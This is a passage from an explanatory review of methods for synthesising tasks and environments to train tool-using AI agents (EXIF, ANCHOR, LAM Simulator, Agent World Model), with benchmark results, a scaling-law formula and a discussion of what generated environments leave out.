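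- Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, start new tasks from points partway through successful demonstrations.
- Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LAM SIMULATOR*, fill human-written templates with new details and compute the correct answers with a program.
- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generate whole applications, each with its own database and tools.

| Method | What it widens | Main risk |
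|---|---|---|
| EXIF | Tasks, and the states that exploration reaches | The explorer's behaviour may be poor |
| ANCHOR | Tasks and states close to existing demonstrations | A model may accept failed attempts as successes |
| LAM Simulator | States and actions within known kinds of task | The templates' authors may miss kinds of task |
| Agent World Model | Tasks, states and actions in new environments | The simulator may be faulty, and its variety depends on the generating model |

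### Exploring before writing the task

A model asked to invent new tasks may not know what the environment allows. In Crafter, a simple survival game, one invented task was to cook raw beef in a furnace, although the game has no raw beef. When a model proposed tasks and then attempted them, fewer than 30 percent of the resulting examples had a feasible task and a trajectory that matched it. With EXIF, in which the model explores first and then writes tasks to fit what it did, the share rose to 85 percent in WebShop and 70 percent in Crafter.

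EXIF then trains a second model, the learner, on the examples. The explorer, GPT-4o, reviews the learner's failures and looks for behaviour that would help. In WebShop, it advised more detailed searches and more attention to options such as size and colour.

| Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, 1,000 training trajectories | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 5.0% |
| Invented tasks | 38.6 | 6.6% |
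| Exploration first, no feedback | 42.1 | 6.6% |
| EXIF, with feedback | 52.6 | 12.4% |

Making the tasks valid did not by itself raise the success rate, and only the version with feedback did much better. That feedback relied on 50 of WebShop's own validation tasks and their rewards, so the method still used some human input. When Qwen2.5-7B also served as the explorer, the results on WebShop were nearly as good.

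A valid task can still come with a poor demonstration. EXIF raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebShop to 7.0 percent, while Zhang and colleagues reached 47.3 percent by training the same model to imitate 1,571 human demonstrations. The two studies' setups differ, but the learner in EXIF was copying GPT-4o, which itself solved only 11.4 percent of the WebShop tasks in that study.

### Branching from a good demonstration

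ANCHOR stays closer to good behaviour by starting with 168 successful attempts by strong agents, which people checked for mistakes, detours and side effects. In each attempt, GPT-5.1 picks three to five points where the screen changes substantially, such as when a menu opens, and proposes new tasks from there. At a list of flights, for example, the new task could be to find direct flights instead of the cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carries out each new task. PC Agent-E's data also contained alternatives at points along good demonstrations, but nobody carried them out.

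If the agent drifts from the task, a model can rewrite the instructions to match what the agent did. For instance, if the agent selects font size 19 instead of 20, the model can change the task to selecting size 19, which turns the mistake into a correct example of a different task. Another model checks whether the final screen satisfies the description. People agreed with this check on 87 of 100 accepted attempts, and most of the disagreements were borderline. The final 1,777 trajectories cost 47 cents each, or about $835 in total.

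On 214 OSWorld tasks that had not served as starting points, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.8 percent before training and 20.6 percent after training on ANCHOR's data. It scored 17.8 percent after training on invented tasks and 16.4 percent after training on human demonstrations from AgentNet. ANCHOR's lead over invented tasks is only six tasks, but its data also gave the highest scores with two other models.

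ANCHOR has an advantage in the comparison with human data because its starting points came from OSWorld's own desktops, whereas AgentNet's annotators used their own computers. Still, ANCHOR's data seems to help beyond one operating system. Adding 600 Windows trajectories to 1,000 from Ubuntu raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the Ubuntu test from 7.9 to nearly 10 percent.

### Templates with answers computed in advance

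LAM Simulator relies less on models to judge the agent's work. A person writes a question with blanks, such as a request for some detail about a film, and the series of tool calls that finds the answer. A model fills in the blanks, and a program computes the correct answer. The agent may get different tools from those in the person's solution, so it has to work out its own.

If the agent makes an invalid call, it receives an error message and can try again. The training data includes only attempts in which the final answer matched the computed one and the agent fixed any error at the next step. The data therefore includes some examples of recovery, but only from mistakes that one action can fix.

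Hoang and colleagues trained each model on 500 of its own accepted attempts. They tested the method on CRMArena, a set of customer-management tasks, and compared it with an approach that uses models to create and judge tasks.

| Training for CRMArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 18.5% |
| A model creates and judges the tasks | 54.6% | 23.2% |
| Human templates, a model judges | 76.8% | 45.5% |
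| Human templates, a program checks | 86.4% | 67.8% |

Training on model-created tasks with a model as the judge made GPT-4o worse. Using human templates for the tasks instead added 22 points, and replacing the model judge with a program added 10 more.

Both models also improved on two kinds of task that were absent from training. GPT-4o mini rose from 10.8 to 87.7 percent on one and from 60.0 to 96.9 percent on the other. GPT-4o, which already scored 81.5 and 97.7 percent, gained only about five points and one point. This suggests that the smaller model mostly learned how to use CRMArena's tools, which helps with every kind of task there.

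Whoever writes a task template must still know how to solve that kind of task. Hoang and colleagues list reliance on predefined tasks and tools as a limitation.

### Generating the whole environment

Agent World Model generates the environments too. A language model produced 1,000 descriptions of applications from the names of 100 popular sites and wrote ten tasks for each application. It then generated a database, sample records, tools and checks to support those tasks. The environments have 35,062 tools in total and cost about $57 per 100 to generate. Agents can practise in many copies at once without spending real money.

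A simulator can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, a simulated booking site might accept a return date before the departure date. The pipeline feeds error messages back to the model so that it can repair its code, but to save money it tolerates errors in up to 10 percent of cases at each stage. Because the automatic checks can also fail, a language model makes the final decision about each attempt, based on the agent's actions and the changes in the database. It can attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent.

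Projects differ widely in how many environments they provide. *EnvSched* (2026) lists sets of 85, 191 and 1,000, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) mentions one with nearly 2,000. To find out what variety is worth, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks. The number of tasks in a selection is

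$$N = A \cdot T \cdot S$$

where $A$ is the number of applications, $T$ is the number of instructions per application, and $S$ is the number of starting databases per instruction. A user might ask for the cheapest flight in four different databases, for example, with other fares in each.

Small and large training sets needed different mixtures. With 64 to 512 tasks, it was best to concentrate on eight applications. From 4,096 tasks upwards, spreading them over all 64 worked best. Additional databases also became more useful as the training set grew. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula for the predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

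$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0+b_T\log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

$D$ measures how much irrelevant data each database contains, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted for each model size. The first factor sets a ceiling that more instructions for the same applications cannot raise. The second describes how closely the agent approaches that ceiling as instructions accumulate.

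The formula's average error was 0.03 on larger training runs that were not used to fit it, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks. Under the first formula, doubling the databases has the same effect as doubling the applications, which is convenient because databases are easier to generate. But Szot and colleagues tested it on only one pipeline, so it may not hold elsewhere.

They also compared two selections of 32,768 tasks each on AppWorld's harder test. The less varied selection used 32 applications, with 1,024 instructions for each and one database per instruction. The more varied selection used 64 applications, with 128 instructions for each and four databases per instruction. It also contained more irrelevant data.

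| Training | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| 32,768 less varied tasks | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
| 32,768 more varied tasks | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| All 458,752 tasks, four passes | 66.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Variety raised the smallest model's score by almost seven points and the largest model's by less than one. Using the full dataset and training for longer helped all three far more. Variety may raise the best score a model can reach, but these models could still improve a lot with more data and training.

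Training on the new tasks was still imitation. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, attempted each task up to four times, and the student models were trained on its first success. Tasks it failed all four times produced no training examples, so the training data excluded the hardest ones.

### What generated worlds leave out

A language model can also simulate the environment by writing the response to each action. *EnvScaler* (2026) warns that such simulations can be inconsistent and lack a lasting record of what has changed. For example, a simulated site might confirm a flight and later show no booking. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues for using a language model to simulate settings such as search engines, which are impractical to reproduce in code.

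Results with simulated responses vary. On AppWorld's harder test, training on two older datasets of this kind lowered the 9B model's score from 26.4 percent to 12.4 and 15.7 percent, while training on a newer one, SimSAT, raised it to 65.4 percent. Simulated responses can evidently work, though these datasets differ in much more than the simulator.

Generated tasks can also look more varied than they are. *BehaviorPilot* (2026) points out that different tasks may exercise the same patterns of tool use while other behaviours get little practice. For example, booking a flight, a hotel and a restaurant might all require only searching, choosing and confirming. *BehaviorPilot* therefore sets targets for the behaviours its tasks should require. Wang, Xu and colleagues limit the number of environments in common categories so that a few types don't dominate.

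Some omissions are deliberate. Agent World Model assumes that the user has already logged in, so its agents do not practise dealing with an expired session. Szot and colleagues divided their applications into eight categories, including shopping, music and finance, with none for travel or government services. Their instructions are always unambiguous and there is no simulated user to answer questions, so an agent trained only on these tasks gets no practice at asking clarifying questions, such as whether someone wants to sit indoors or outdoors.
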